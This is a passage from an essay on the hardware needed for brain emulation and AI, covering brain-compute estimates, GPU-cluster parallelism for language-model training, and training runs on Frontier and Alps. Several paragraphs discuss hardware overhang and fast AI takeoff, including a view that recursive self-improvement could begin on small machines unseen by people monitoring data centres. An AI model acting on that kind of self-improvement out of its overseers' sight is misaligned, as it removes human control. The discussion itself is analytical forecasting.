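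The fastest machine on the TOP500 list in both June and November 2026 was LineShine, in Shenzhen, which reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (TOP500, 2026). That is twice the printed figure for level 4, or about a fifth of the recalculated one. Level 5 would need a machine about 4,500 times faster. Sandberg and Bostrom's more optimistic forecast was that $1 million would buy a level 4 machine by 2019. In 2026 only five machines on the list reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and all of them cost far more than $1 million.

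These comparisons assume that the processors never wait for data. LineShine's score comes from a benchmark that does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. On HPCG, a benchmark that moves much more data for each calculation, it reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 1% of that score. If a spiking network ran as inefficiently as HPCG, LineShine, the world's fastest listed supercomputer, would be 45 times too slow for even the lower level 4 figure.

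Memory is also a problem. At eight bytes per connection, level 4 needs 8,000 TB. The H100, an Nvidia GPU that AI companies have bought in huge numbers since 2022, has 80 GB of memory and peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. A thousand H100s could do 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, but holding the connections would take 100,000. The network would then have to carry spikes between all those GPUs.

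Sandberg and Bostrom listed bandwidth between processors as a requirement, but their tables of what each level needs cover only memory and arithmetic. They thought brain models suited parallel machines, because neurons all act at once and mostly affect their neighbours. But each neuron has thousands of connections, which made communication between processors "a major bottleneck".

Some of the surveyed teams had found ways around this problem. One team ran 8 million simple neurons, each with 6,300 synapses, on 4,096 processors of an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, only ten times slower than real time. The program collected all the spikes going from one node to another and sent them as a single message. Another team simulated 22 million neurons in more detail. Their program sped up in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 it had an overhead of 23%.

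In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich had simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, on a Beowulf cluster of 27 processors. To save memory, the program regenerated each connection whenever it needed one instead of storing them all. A copy of a real brain couldn't use this shortcut, because its particular connections hold what the person has learned. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. Saying that a cluster can run a network of this size can therefore mean little unless the speed and method are also given.

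Sandberg and Bostrom also noticed that memory was getting cheaper much faster than its access times were improving. The amount of memory a dollar could buy rose tenfold every 4.8 years, while a tenfold improvement in access times took about 19 years. They thought this might favour many processors, each with its own memory, over a few very powerful ones. Leitl had wanted a similar design in 1999, and designers of neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in hardware, want one today.

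### Counting signals

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) attempts to measure the brain's communication directly. The unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from Graph500, which ranks supercomputers on a task that is nearly all data movement. The machine receives a huge random network of points and links. It starts at one point and visits that point's neighbours, then their neighbours, until it has reached every point it can. Its score is the number of links divided by the time taken.

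To put the brain on this scale, AI Impacts treated each synapse as a link and each spike that crosses it as one traversal:

TEPS of the brain = number of synapses × average spikes per second

With 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1–2 spikes per second, the brain is estimated to perform the equivalent of 18 trillion to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best computer by this measure in November 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore, reached about 23 trillion, which put it somewhere between slightly ahead of the brain and nearly 30 times behind it.

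Computers have since reached speeds well within the range estimated for the brain. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, ranked first in June 2025 with about 204 trillion TEPS, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025). NVIDIA took first place in November 2025 with 410 trillion, using 8,192 H100 GPUs. That is 23 times the low estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of the high one.

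The winner was also a conventional cluster. Graph500 lists Fugaku with 152,064 nodes and Fujitsu's own Tofu network, and the Dallas machine with InfiniBand, which anyone can buy. This counts against the view that only an exotic machine could move data as fast as a brain.

The Dallas cluster's score doesn't show that it could run a brain, though. Its test network had 35 trillion links, while AI Impacts estimated that the brain has at least 180 trillion synapses. The score also counts every link, even though the fastest programs for this benchmark skip most of them. They can do this because a point needs no further checking once the search has reached it, but a brain simulation can't skip spikes in this way.

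TEPS is also a poor measure of delay. At 410 trillion TEPS, the search took about 85 milliseconds and had only a handful of rounds, so each round lasted many milliseconds. A brain simulation that updates every millisecond needs its processors to exchange spikes about that often, sending much less data each time, so delays would matter more.

In some ways the brain is easier to handle than the benchmark. Many of its links are local, whereas the benchmark's are random, so a programmer could put neighbouring neurons on the same node and send much less data over the network.

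AI Impacts guessed that brain-level TEPS would cost less than $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. At the Dallas cluster's speed per GPU, matching the low estimate for the brain would take about 360 H100s. To meet the forecast, each would have to rent for under 28 cents an hour, and cloud companies charge several times that.

### Doing the same work, and the hardware overhang

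In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does, whether or not the software copied the way a brain works. One of his methods multiplied an estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. After comparing several methods, he thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. He thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second would be needed.

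His range is far below the requirement for level 5 mainly because he counts work only when a spike arrives. The level 5 program updates every compartment 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened there.

The table converts the estimates into H100s and shows how many brains' worth of hardware already exists by each measure. For existing hardware, it uses a November 2026 count by the research company Epoch AI, which put the largest known AI data centres at the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s in total. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports the count. The conversion uses peak speeds and assumes that the Dallas cluster's TEPS would grow in proportion to its size, so it overstates what the hardware can do.

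| Estimate | Requirement for one brain | H100s for one brain | Brains on 15.8 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, arithmetic for the same work | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 0.01–100 | 160,000–1.6 billion |
| AI Impacts, signals between neurons | 18–640 trillion TEPS | 360–12,800 | 1,200–44,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4, arithmetic | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (as printed) | 1,000 | 16,000 |
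| Level 4, memory | 8,000 TB | 100,000 | 160 |
| Level 5, arithmetic | 10²² FLOP per second | 10 million | 1 or 2 |
| Level 6, arithmetic | 10²⁵ FLOP per second | 10 billion | none |

These numbers matter for an idea called hardware overhang. If the right program is harder to find than the hardware is to build, computers will keep improving while researchers search. The first capable AI may then need far less hardware than exists, and its owners could run it much faster or make millions of copies within days. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that a long wait for software would make such a jump more likely. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the idea a "computing overhang" in 2012, and Nick Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2014).

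By Carlsmith's figures, the overhang is already very large. If each copy fits on one GPU or one node, slow networks hardly matter, because the copies can work separately and exchange messages as people do. But if an AI needs level 5 detail, there is no overhang, and each copy would need more hardware than any single data centre has.

The argument also assumes that hardware plays little part in finding the program. If researchers can find it only by filling the largest clusters with experiments and training runs, the search will use much of the spare computing power. Some overhang would remain even then, because a cluster that has finished training an AI can run many copies of it.

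### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the search needs little hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that the human cortex runs a fairly simple, undiscovered learning algorithm that is much better than language models at working things out for itself, as humans did in going from stone tools to spacecraft with no one more advanced to imitate. He expects an AI built on such an algorithm to need very little computing to train. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that a single high-end gaming PC of that year could probably run a human-level AI at human speed.

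He also expects a short gap between an unimpressive version and a superhuman one. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A system that has to work everything out for itself might be of little use until it was nearly as capable as a person, and by then its developers would need only a little more research to surpass that level. If he is right, a small team could start recursive self-improvement on a machine far smaller than a Beowulf cluster of GPUs, and people monitoring data centres would get no warning.

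The brain is proof that some learning algorithm can reach human intelligence with the resources a brain has, and another algorithm might need even fewer. But it gives no reason to think that every intelligent program needs the brain's wiring. Neurons are slow and each does only its own work, so a brain needs a physical connection for every link between them. A processor can do the work of millions of neurons in turn and keep most of their signals inside one chip. AI Impacts similarly warned that a different architecture might have different bottlenecks. So the TEPS range is a requirement for simulating a brain's connections, and an AI that works differently could need much more or much less communication.

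However, the budget is a poor guide to what the first working version would need. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make brains efficient, while first implementations of new algorithms are often wasteful. If the first version needed a thousand times Carlsmith's middle figure, it would require 1,000 H100s running at peak speed. That hardware would need a data centre rather than a basement, and communication between nodes would matter again.

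Paul Christiano had made a more general objection in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He expected an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is great at it, so the world would see the change begin. Byrnes can accept that the mediocre version comes first, but he thinks people will mostly ignore it because language models will be better at everything it does. They disagree about whether a half-working version would be useful enough to attract money and competitors, and none exists to examine.

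Learning also takes time. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. One H100 at peak speed would also need thirty years. To finish in a month, the developers would have to run the brain about 360 times faster than real time. Each millisecond of brain time would then last about 3 microseconds, roughly the delay of a single message between nodes in a modern cluster. They could try having many copies learn different things and combining the results, but nobody knows whether Byrnes's algorithm would allow it.

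The largest gap in the inference is that it leaves out the computation needed to find the algorithm. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the evolutionary line leading to humans had done about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The 15.8 million H100s in the table would need about 200 billion years to do as much. Leitl's plan to evolve a mind by brute force therefore looks impractical, unless his search could be vastly more efficient than nature's. Human researchers don't search blindly, and they can study the brain itself, so they should need far less computation. But we can't work out how much less from the computation the brain uses to run, since a short program can take a very long time to find.

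AI systems might do some of that searching. Byrnes considered the objection that language models will discover the new algorithm before people do, but he doubted they would be capable enough. If they did discover it, recursive self-improvement would already have started on conventional clusters, and the brain-like algorithm would be one of its products.

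## 2012–2026: how neural network training was fitted to clusters

Nobody has yet found the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects. Laboratories have instead developed large neural networks, which they train on clusters of thousands of GPUs. Clusters suit this training because nearly all the arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, and programmers know before a run starts which processors will have to exchange which data.

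A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable numbers called parameters, applies a few simple functions, and passes the result to the next layer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. It processes many tokens at once, so their lists form a matrix, and each layer multiplies one large matrix by another.

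In *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the computer scientist Torsten Hoefler gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which multiplies matrices of 12,288 × 12,288 numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices takes about 1.9 trillion multiplications but involves only 300 million input numbers. Each number is used in 12,288 multiplications, so a processor can fetch it once and use it many times.

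This removes most of the problem Leitl saw in ordinary processors such as the K6-2, which could move only 0.6 bytes to and from memory per FLOP. NVIDIA's current data-centre GPU, Rubin, moves 19.2 TB/s and peaks at 4 quadrillion 16-bit FLOP per second. That is about 0.005 bytes per FLOP, less than a hundredth of the K6-2's ratio. A cellular automaton would leave almost all of Rubin's arithmetic units idle. But multiplying two GPT-3 matrices needs as little as 0.0002 bytes per FLOP, if the processor reads each input and writes each result only once.

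The smaller operations between the matrix multiplications are still limited by Leitl's bottleneck. In Hoefler's breakdown, they account for 0.2% of the FLOP but 39% of the running time, because they do so little arithmetic on each number they fetch.

### One training step

Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps. In the forward pass of each step, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. The program measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, it works through the layers in reverse to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. This gives one number per parameter, called a gradient. A routine called the optimiser then changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

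For each token, the forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, so a training step uses about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Nearly every training step performs the same operations in the same order on arrays of the same size, so engineers can plan the traffic between machines once and reuse the plan. Training therefore has very little of the unpredictability that, as Yudkowsky conceded in 2001, makes a program hard to divide between machines.

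Early neural network training hardly needed links between computers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that drew wide attention to neural networks. They split the model across the two GPUs because it didn't fit in one GPU's memory. As models grew, engineers developed four main ways of dividing the work, and large training runs now combine several of them.

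### Data parallelism

Data parallelism splits each batch of text among several copies of the model, so each copy computes different gradients. Once per step, before the optimiser updates the weights, a collective operation called an all-reduce adds these gradients together so that every copy makes the same change.

Sending everything to one coordinator would cause the slowdown in the first model of Rogers's argument. Most large systems avoid this, often with a ring. Amer, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*, describe how it works. Each of N copies cuts its gradients into N pieces. At each stage, every copy passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After N − 1 stages, each copy holds one piece of the finished sum. The finished pieces then travel round the ring for another N − 1 stages until every copy has them all. If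 the gradients take up D bytes, each copy sends

2 × D × (N − 1)/N

bytes. This is 1.5D for four copies and never exceeds 2D, however many copies there are. The method did not come from AI laboratories. The *'AI hardware' directory*, a bibliography on Gwern Branwen's website, lists a 2009 paper on efficient all-reduce algorithms for "clusters of workstations".

Take a model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per gradient, its gradients take up 140 GB, so with many copies each copy sends about 280 GB per step. Suppose each copy occupies 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips for AI arithmetic), and each accelerator has its own 50 GB/s network link. Each handles the gradients for its own share of the parameters, so all the links work at once:

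280 GB ÷ (64 × 50 GB/s) ≈ 0.09 seconds

Now suppose each copy processes 250,000 tokens per step and each accelerator achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation takes

(6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 250,000) ÷ (64 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.1 seconds

The exchange therefore takes about 2% as long as the computation. The accelerators can also do much of the exchange while the backward pass is still running, because the gradients for the last layers are ready first.

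These assumptions are close to what Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. In one arrangement, each copy of the model processed about 262,000 tokens per step, and each GPU had a 400-gigabit (50 GB/s) connection and achieved 430 trillion FLOP per second.

The size of the model makes no difference to the 2%. If a model has P parameters, and each copy processes T tokens on A accelerators, each with F FLOP per second and a link of B bytes per second, then

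communication time ÷ computing time = (4P/(AB)) ÷ (6PT/(AF)) = 2F/(3TB)

P and A cancel out. A model ten times larger takes ten times longer both to synchronise and to compute. The amount of text each copy processes between exchanges matters instead. Laboratories can't raise this amount without limit, because beyond the critical batch size, more data per step saves few steps. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, it kept the total batch the same and gave each copy half as much text. Utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic speed that the program achieved, fell from 43% to 41%.

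The same formula can be applied to LosLobos, a cluster from 2000, whose nodes could each do about 1.5 billion FLOP per second and had a Myrinet link of 160 MB/s. With the same amount of text per copy, communication would have taken about 0.002% as long as the computation. The network was therefore more than adequate for this part of the job, but the cluster lacked computing power. The computation that took 4.1 seconds in the example would have taken all of LosLobos more than three days at peak speed, and Meta's schedule for its largest model ran to 1.2 million steps, each involving many copies.

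### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Data parallelism alone is not enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters, because a copy doesn't fit on one accelerator. The parameters, the gradients and the optimiser's record of earlier gradients commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. That comes to 1.1 TB, far more than the 80 GB in an H100.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. Every accelerator multiplies the same tokens by its own slice of the matrix, and they combine the partial results before going on. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes a split that needs four all-reduce operations per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

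Tensor parallelism produces far more traffic than exchanging gradients. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers, like Meta's Llama models of that size. The 64 accelerators form eight groups of eight, and each group holds ten layers and splits every matrix eight ways. By Narayanan and colleagues' formula, each accelerator then sends about 290 GB per step, compared with 4.4 GB for its share of the gradients. This would take 5.7 seconds over a 50 GB/s network link, longer than the computation itself. It takes about 0.6 seconds over the links inside an H100 node, which carry 450 GB/s in each direction. The accelerators also need the combined result before they can continue, so this traffic is harder to overlap with computation. For these reasons, engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a node.

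Pipeline parallelism splits the sequence of layers into stages, as in the eight groups above. The first group runs its ten layers and sends the results to the second, and so on, and the backward pass runs in reverse order. The groups send only each token's list of numbers between stages. In the example, that is about 1 GB per accelerator per step if the eight accelerators in a group share the sending, which the ordinary network can carry easily.

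The cost is idle time. The last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first group has to wait for the backward pass to return. Engineers reduce the wait by cutting the batch into m microbatches, so that the first group can start on the second microbatch while the next group works on the first. With p stages, the idle time as a share of useful computing time is

(p − 1)/m

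With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, the idle time is 22%. Narayanan and colleagues reduced it further by giving each accelerator several short runs of layers instead of one long one. Two runs each would cut the idle time to 11% but double the traffic between stages.

"Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM" (2021) combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism on up to 3,072 GPUs. Training reached 45% of peak speed for a 76-billion-parameter model, with each copy spread over 32 GPUs, and 52% for a trillion-parameter model. The paper measured only training steps on the larger model and estimated that a full run would take 84 days. A bad combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed on the same machine.

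### Expert parallelism

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the large matrices in a layer with many smaller sets of matrices, called experts. A small network called a router picks a few experts for each token. This lets the model have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

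Expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators. Amer and colleagues describe two exchanges in each expert layer during the forward pass. The first sends each token's numbers to the accelerators that hold its experts, and the second brings the results back. The backward pass needs similar exchanges. The experts can't start computing until the tokens arrive, so this traffic is also hard to overlap with computation.

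This is the least predictable traffic in training, because the text affects where each token goes. If one expert receives many more tokens than the others, the other accelerators have to wait for the one running it. Developers make the traffic more regular by fixing how many experts each token uses and training the router to spread tokens evenly.

The table compares the four kinds of parallelism. The last column shows how much data each accelerator sends per step in the 70-billion-parameter example, which has no experts.

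| Parallelism | What it splits | What accelerators send | How often | Usual link | Sent in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Batch of text | Gradients | Once per step | Network between nodes | 4.4 GB |
| Pipeline | Sequence of layers | Tokens' numbers at the end of a stage | Once per microbatch in each direction | Network between nodes | ~1 GB |
| Tensor | Matrices within a layer | Partial results | Four times per layer per microbatch | Fast links within a node | ~290 GB |
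| Expert | Set of experts | Tokens' numbers, to the experts and back | Twice per expert layer in each direction | Fast links as far as possible, then the network | – |

Meta arranged its training by the same principle, with tensor parallelism inside each eight-GPU server and data parallelism over the longest distances. It also saved money on the network by providing full bandwidth only within groups of 3,072 GPUs. The links between groups had a seventh of the capacity needed for full bandwidth. A cluster for less predictable programs would have needed more capacity between groups.

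### What changed inside the machine

Since 2012, GPUs have gained matrix units, circuits that only multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the results. The Rubin GPU peaks at 130 trillion FLOP per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but at 4,000 trillion in 16-bit matrix work, about thirty times as much.

Lower precision accounts for a large part of the gain. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory, and they take less time to send. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision surprisingly well. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, training partly in 8-bit numbers reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion FLOP per second for training in 4-bit numbers, nearly nine times its 16-bit speed.

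Manufacturers also moved memory closer to the processor by stacking memory chips and mounting them beside it. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of this high-bandwidth memory. The 1.1 TB of parameters, gradients and optimiser records in the example would just fit on four Rubin GPUs, compared with 14 H100s.

The last hardware change is in the links between accelerators. A fast-link domain is a group of accelerators joined by connections much faster than the ordinary network. It used to be a single node with eight GPUs. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 it is a rack of 72, where each GPU has 3 TB/s inside the rack and 0.45 TB/s to the network outside, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Both figures include traffic in both directions. NVIDIA has given higher figures elsewhere, such as the 3.6 TB/s per GPU that ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported from a company talk in August.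 The rack's switches can also do some of the addition in an all-reduce.

The network outside the rack has improved about as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If Rubin achieved 40% of its 16-bit peak, the formula 2F/(3TB) would again give a communication share of about 2% with 250,000 tokens per copy. At 40% of its 4-bit peak, the share would rise to about 17%, assuming the copies still exchanged 16-bit gradients, because the arithmetic would take less time and the communication would not.

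Programming also changed. Researchers now mostly use frameworks like PyTorch to write operations on whole arrays, such as matrix multiplication, instead of writing MPI sends and receives. Other software then divides the arrays and inserts the collective operations. With GSPMD, a Google compiler that the *'AI hardware' directory* dates to 2021, the programmer marks how to divide a few of the arrays and the compiler works out the rest.

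Yudkowsky wanted an AI compiler that could do this for any program. People built a much more limited version, which is for programs that consist mainly of regular array operations and leaves a lot of work to its users. Narayanan and colleagues chose their arrangement using rules of thumb, and Meta wrote software to predict how much memory each arrangement would need and how fast it would run.

Neural network training software still relies on message passing. According to Hoefler, nearly all AI training runs over NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collective operations, whose developer borrowed heavily from MPI. That overstates NCCL's share, because Google trains its models on its own chips with other software, but those chips also depend on collective operations.

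### What DeepSeek still found in the way

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek describe in unusual detail the limits that developers still run into. They trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. The H800's links within a node carry 200 GB/s in each direction, compared with 450 GB/s for the H100. In practice, the team got about 160 GB/s within a node and 40 GB/s between nodes.

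These links were too slow for tensor parallelism, so DeepSeek avoided it in training and relied on pipeline and expert parallelism. DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Each token uses eight of 256 experts, which could have been on eight different nodes, so DeepSeek restricted the router to experts on at most four. If two of a token's experts are on the same node, the token's data crosses the network once, and the faster links inside the node pass it on. This at least halves the network traffic compared with the worst case.

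Communication also took up as many as 20 of the 132 cores on each GPU, which forwarded data, converted formats and added up results instead of computing the model. In 8-bit arithmetic, the matrix units kept too few digits when adding up long sums. The team worked around this by moving partial results to other circuits, which took extra time. It also designed a more accurate format for sending numbers but dropped it because encoding and decoding could add 50–100% to the communication overhead.

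A training step took 19.9 seconds, including about 2 seconds of waiting for the pipeline to fill and empty. Zhao and colleagues measured utilisation at about 43%, which is somewhat too high because they compared against the GPU's 16-bit peak, although much of the work used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

The network is a greater problem when a trained model such as DeepSeek-V3 writes text, because it produces tokens one after another and each has to pass through all 61 layers. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with 50 GB/s links, communication alone would limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second per user. With 900 GB/s links, as in the 72-GPU rack before Rubin, the limit would be about 1,200. These are theoretical maximums that nobody has tested, but they show that a machine can be good at training and still be slow at a long chain of thought.

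DeepSeek mostly asks hardware makers for a better cluster, with a single network inside and between nodes, a separate processor to handle communication, and matrix units that add more accurately. It also suggests larger changes, such as stacking memory directly on top of the processor and building a computer from a whole silicon wafer.

### Radical change or adaptation

The case that the change was radical is strongest inside the rack. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the 72 GPUs as behaving like a single accelerator, and a node in a Beowulf cluster had nothing comparable. Most of the Rubin chip's arithmetic capacity is useless to programs that can't work with low-precision matrices. Its peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, is 33 trillion FLOP per second, less than a hundredth of its 16-bit matrix speed. Programmers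 also stopped writing most of the message-passing code themselves. Someone who said in 2000 that AI needed new processors, faster links and a new way of programming could fairly claim to have been right.

Hoefler notes that when training combines data, pipeline and tensor parallelism, the traffic largely follows a three-dimensional grid with its ends joined. Leitl's cubic lattice of processors would have suited that pattern, although the links in the tensor direction would have needed to be much faster than the others.

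But neural networks could succeed before anyone built this machine. AlexNet ran on hardware made for video games, and its success gave manufacturers a reason to add matrix units. Larger models then gave them a reason to improve the memory and links. At every stage, laboratories trained useful models on the machines they had, and most of their programs carried over to the next generation. The largest systems are still clusters of nodes that exchange messages over a network, using methods already developed in scientific computing.

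The hardware therefore changed through a series of adaptations, though together they transformed the node. The models changed too, as DeepSeek's router shows. This is closer to Leitl's view that the machine and the program had to develop together than to Yudkowsky's plan, in which the software came first. Neither man's theory of how an AI would adapt was tested, because human engineers made nearly all the changes.

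Neural networks also succeeded partly because they suited the available hardware. An approach that needed one large shared memory would have been slow and expensive to try, so researchers may have abandoned good ideas that ran badly on GPUs. Some other routes to AI might not have worked on clusters, even though neural networks did.

For an AI that improves neural networks, however, the hardest part of the old problem is gone. Finney worried that an AI might never program well enough to use the computers it needed, but today's language models start with programs that people have already fitted to the cluster.

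## 2023–2026: language models on scientific supercomputers

Meta and DeepSeek trained their models on clusters they had bought for AI. Governments also own large clusters, mostly for simulating things like weather, materials and nuclear explosions. Since 2023, several groups have trained language models on these government machines. These runs are the most direct test of whether a conventional supercomputer is good enough for the training that a self-improving AI would have to do.

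### Ten steps on Frontier

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first computer on the TOP500 list to exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Each of its nodes has four AMD cards, and each card holds two processors that programs treat as separate GPUs. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) measured how fast Frontier could train models with 22 billion, 175 billion and a trillion parameters.

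The team first had to adapt the usual training programs, which came from NVIDIA. They translated the NVIDIA-specific code with an automatic tool and worked with AMD on replacements for some libraries. A search program then tried different combinations of parallelism on the 175-billion-parameter model. Many attempts ran out of memory, though this happened less often as the search went on.

A trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 TB of memory, and each GPU has 64 GB. Each copy of the model ran on 512 GPUs, divided into 64 pipeline stages of eight GPUs. Each stage fit inside one node, so tensor parallelism, which has the heaviest traffic, did not have to cross between nodes.

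| Parameters | FLOP per second per GPU | Utilisation | Most GPUs in the scaling tests | Weak scaling | Strong scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 trillion | 38% | – | – | – |
| 175 billion | 69.2 trillion | 36% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 32% | 3,072 | 100% | 87% |

In a weak-scaling test, the batch grows with the number of GPUs. A result of 100% means that tripling the GPUs from 1,024 to 3,072 also tripled the training speed of the trillion-parameter model. A strong-scaling test keeps the total batch fixed, which is harder because each copy has less to compute between exchanges. Frontier's network performed well in both tests, but 3,072 GPUs are only 4% of the machine.

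Articles soon claimed that Oak Ridge had trained a trillion-parameter model. Glenn Lockwood, who had recently started a job designing AI systems, corrected them in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*. The team had run the model for ten steps, enough to measure its speed but far too few to teach it anything. Dash and colleagues had written that finishing a model was not their aim. Lockwood still thought the result important because it showed that efficient training didn't depend on NVIDIA's GPUs, network or software.

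Ten steps are a fair test of speed because every training step does nearly the same work. They can't show whether a machine would keep running for months or whether a model would learn well from such large batches.

### A finished model on Alps

Apertus, a Swiss family of language models released in September 2025, provides much of the missing evidence. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained the models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) on the centre's machine, Alps. Alps is a less pure test of conventional supercomputers than Frontier, because its main section consists of 10,752 GH200s, each joining a CPU to an NVIDIA GPU from the same generation as the H100. But Alps also runs climate models and other simulations, and its network is the same make as Frontier's.

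*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 GH200s. This appears to be the largest completed run on a public research machine with published figures this detailed.

Dividing the FLOP by the GPU-hours gives about 310 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, or 32% of the GH200's nominal 16-bit peak, the same utilisation as in the trillion-parameter test on Frontier. Meta and DeepSeek reached 41–43% on clusters meant for AI, so the two research machines were roughly a quarter less efficient. The comparison is loose because the models and GPUs differed, and because CSCS limits the power of each GH200, which keeps it from reaching its nominal peak.

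The Apertus team also tested strong scaling by holding the batch at 16.8 million tokens and increasing the number of GPUs from 32 to 4,096. The speed per GPU at 4,096 was 80% of the speed at 32.

Researchers have also finished training smaller models on other public machines. The French model Lucie 7B used 574,564 H100 GPU-hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer, about a tenth of the Apertus figure, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes work on Aurora, a US machine with Intel GPUs. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. They also ran a 220-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on up to 12,288 processors, a tenth of the machine, and kept about 90% of the speed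 per processor. They trained the larger model on only 100 billion tokens, so that run was a scaling test like Frontier's. The team works for Intel, which has an interest in the result.

### What went wrong on Alps

At full scale, something failed on Alps every few hours. The team saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model and the optimiser's records) every 250 steps. With 4,096 GPUs, 250 steps take about 24 minutes, so a crash usually meant less than half an hour of lost training, plus the time to restart. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with such overheads, repeating the run would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. That is nearly 50% more than the 6 million they counted for the main run.

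*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the failures from the engineers' side. Hardly any involved neural networks as such. Other users' programs slowed the shared file system, which slowed training until the team moved its data to solid-state drives (SSDs). The GH200 lets its CPU and GPU share memory, and Linux sometimes filled the GPU's part with cached files, leaving too little for the model. Nodes kept crashing because of a Linux bug that programmers had fixed in 2022 but that was still in the newest version CSCS had approved for Alps.

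Rare faults became common as jobs grew. In a later stage of training, two programs on the same node occasionally picked the same port number, an address for network messages, and the job failed. In a small job the chance was about 0.6%. If that is the chance for each node, the chance that at least one of 256 nodes fails is

1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ ≈ 79%

which is close to the 78% that Coles and colleagues give. The job was impractical at that size until they fixed the fault.

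The network caused two kinds of delay. Small control messages got stuck behind bulk data when the network was busy. A change to the communication software gave the control messages a faster path. The training program also performed many small collective operations, each with its own fixed delay, so the engineers combined them into fewer, larger ones. Programmers of Beowulf clusters used the same remedy.

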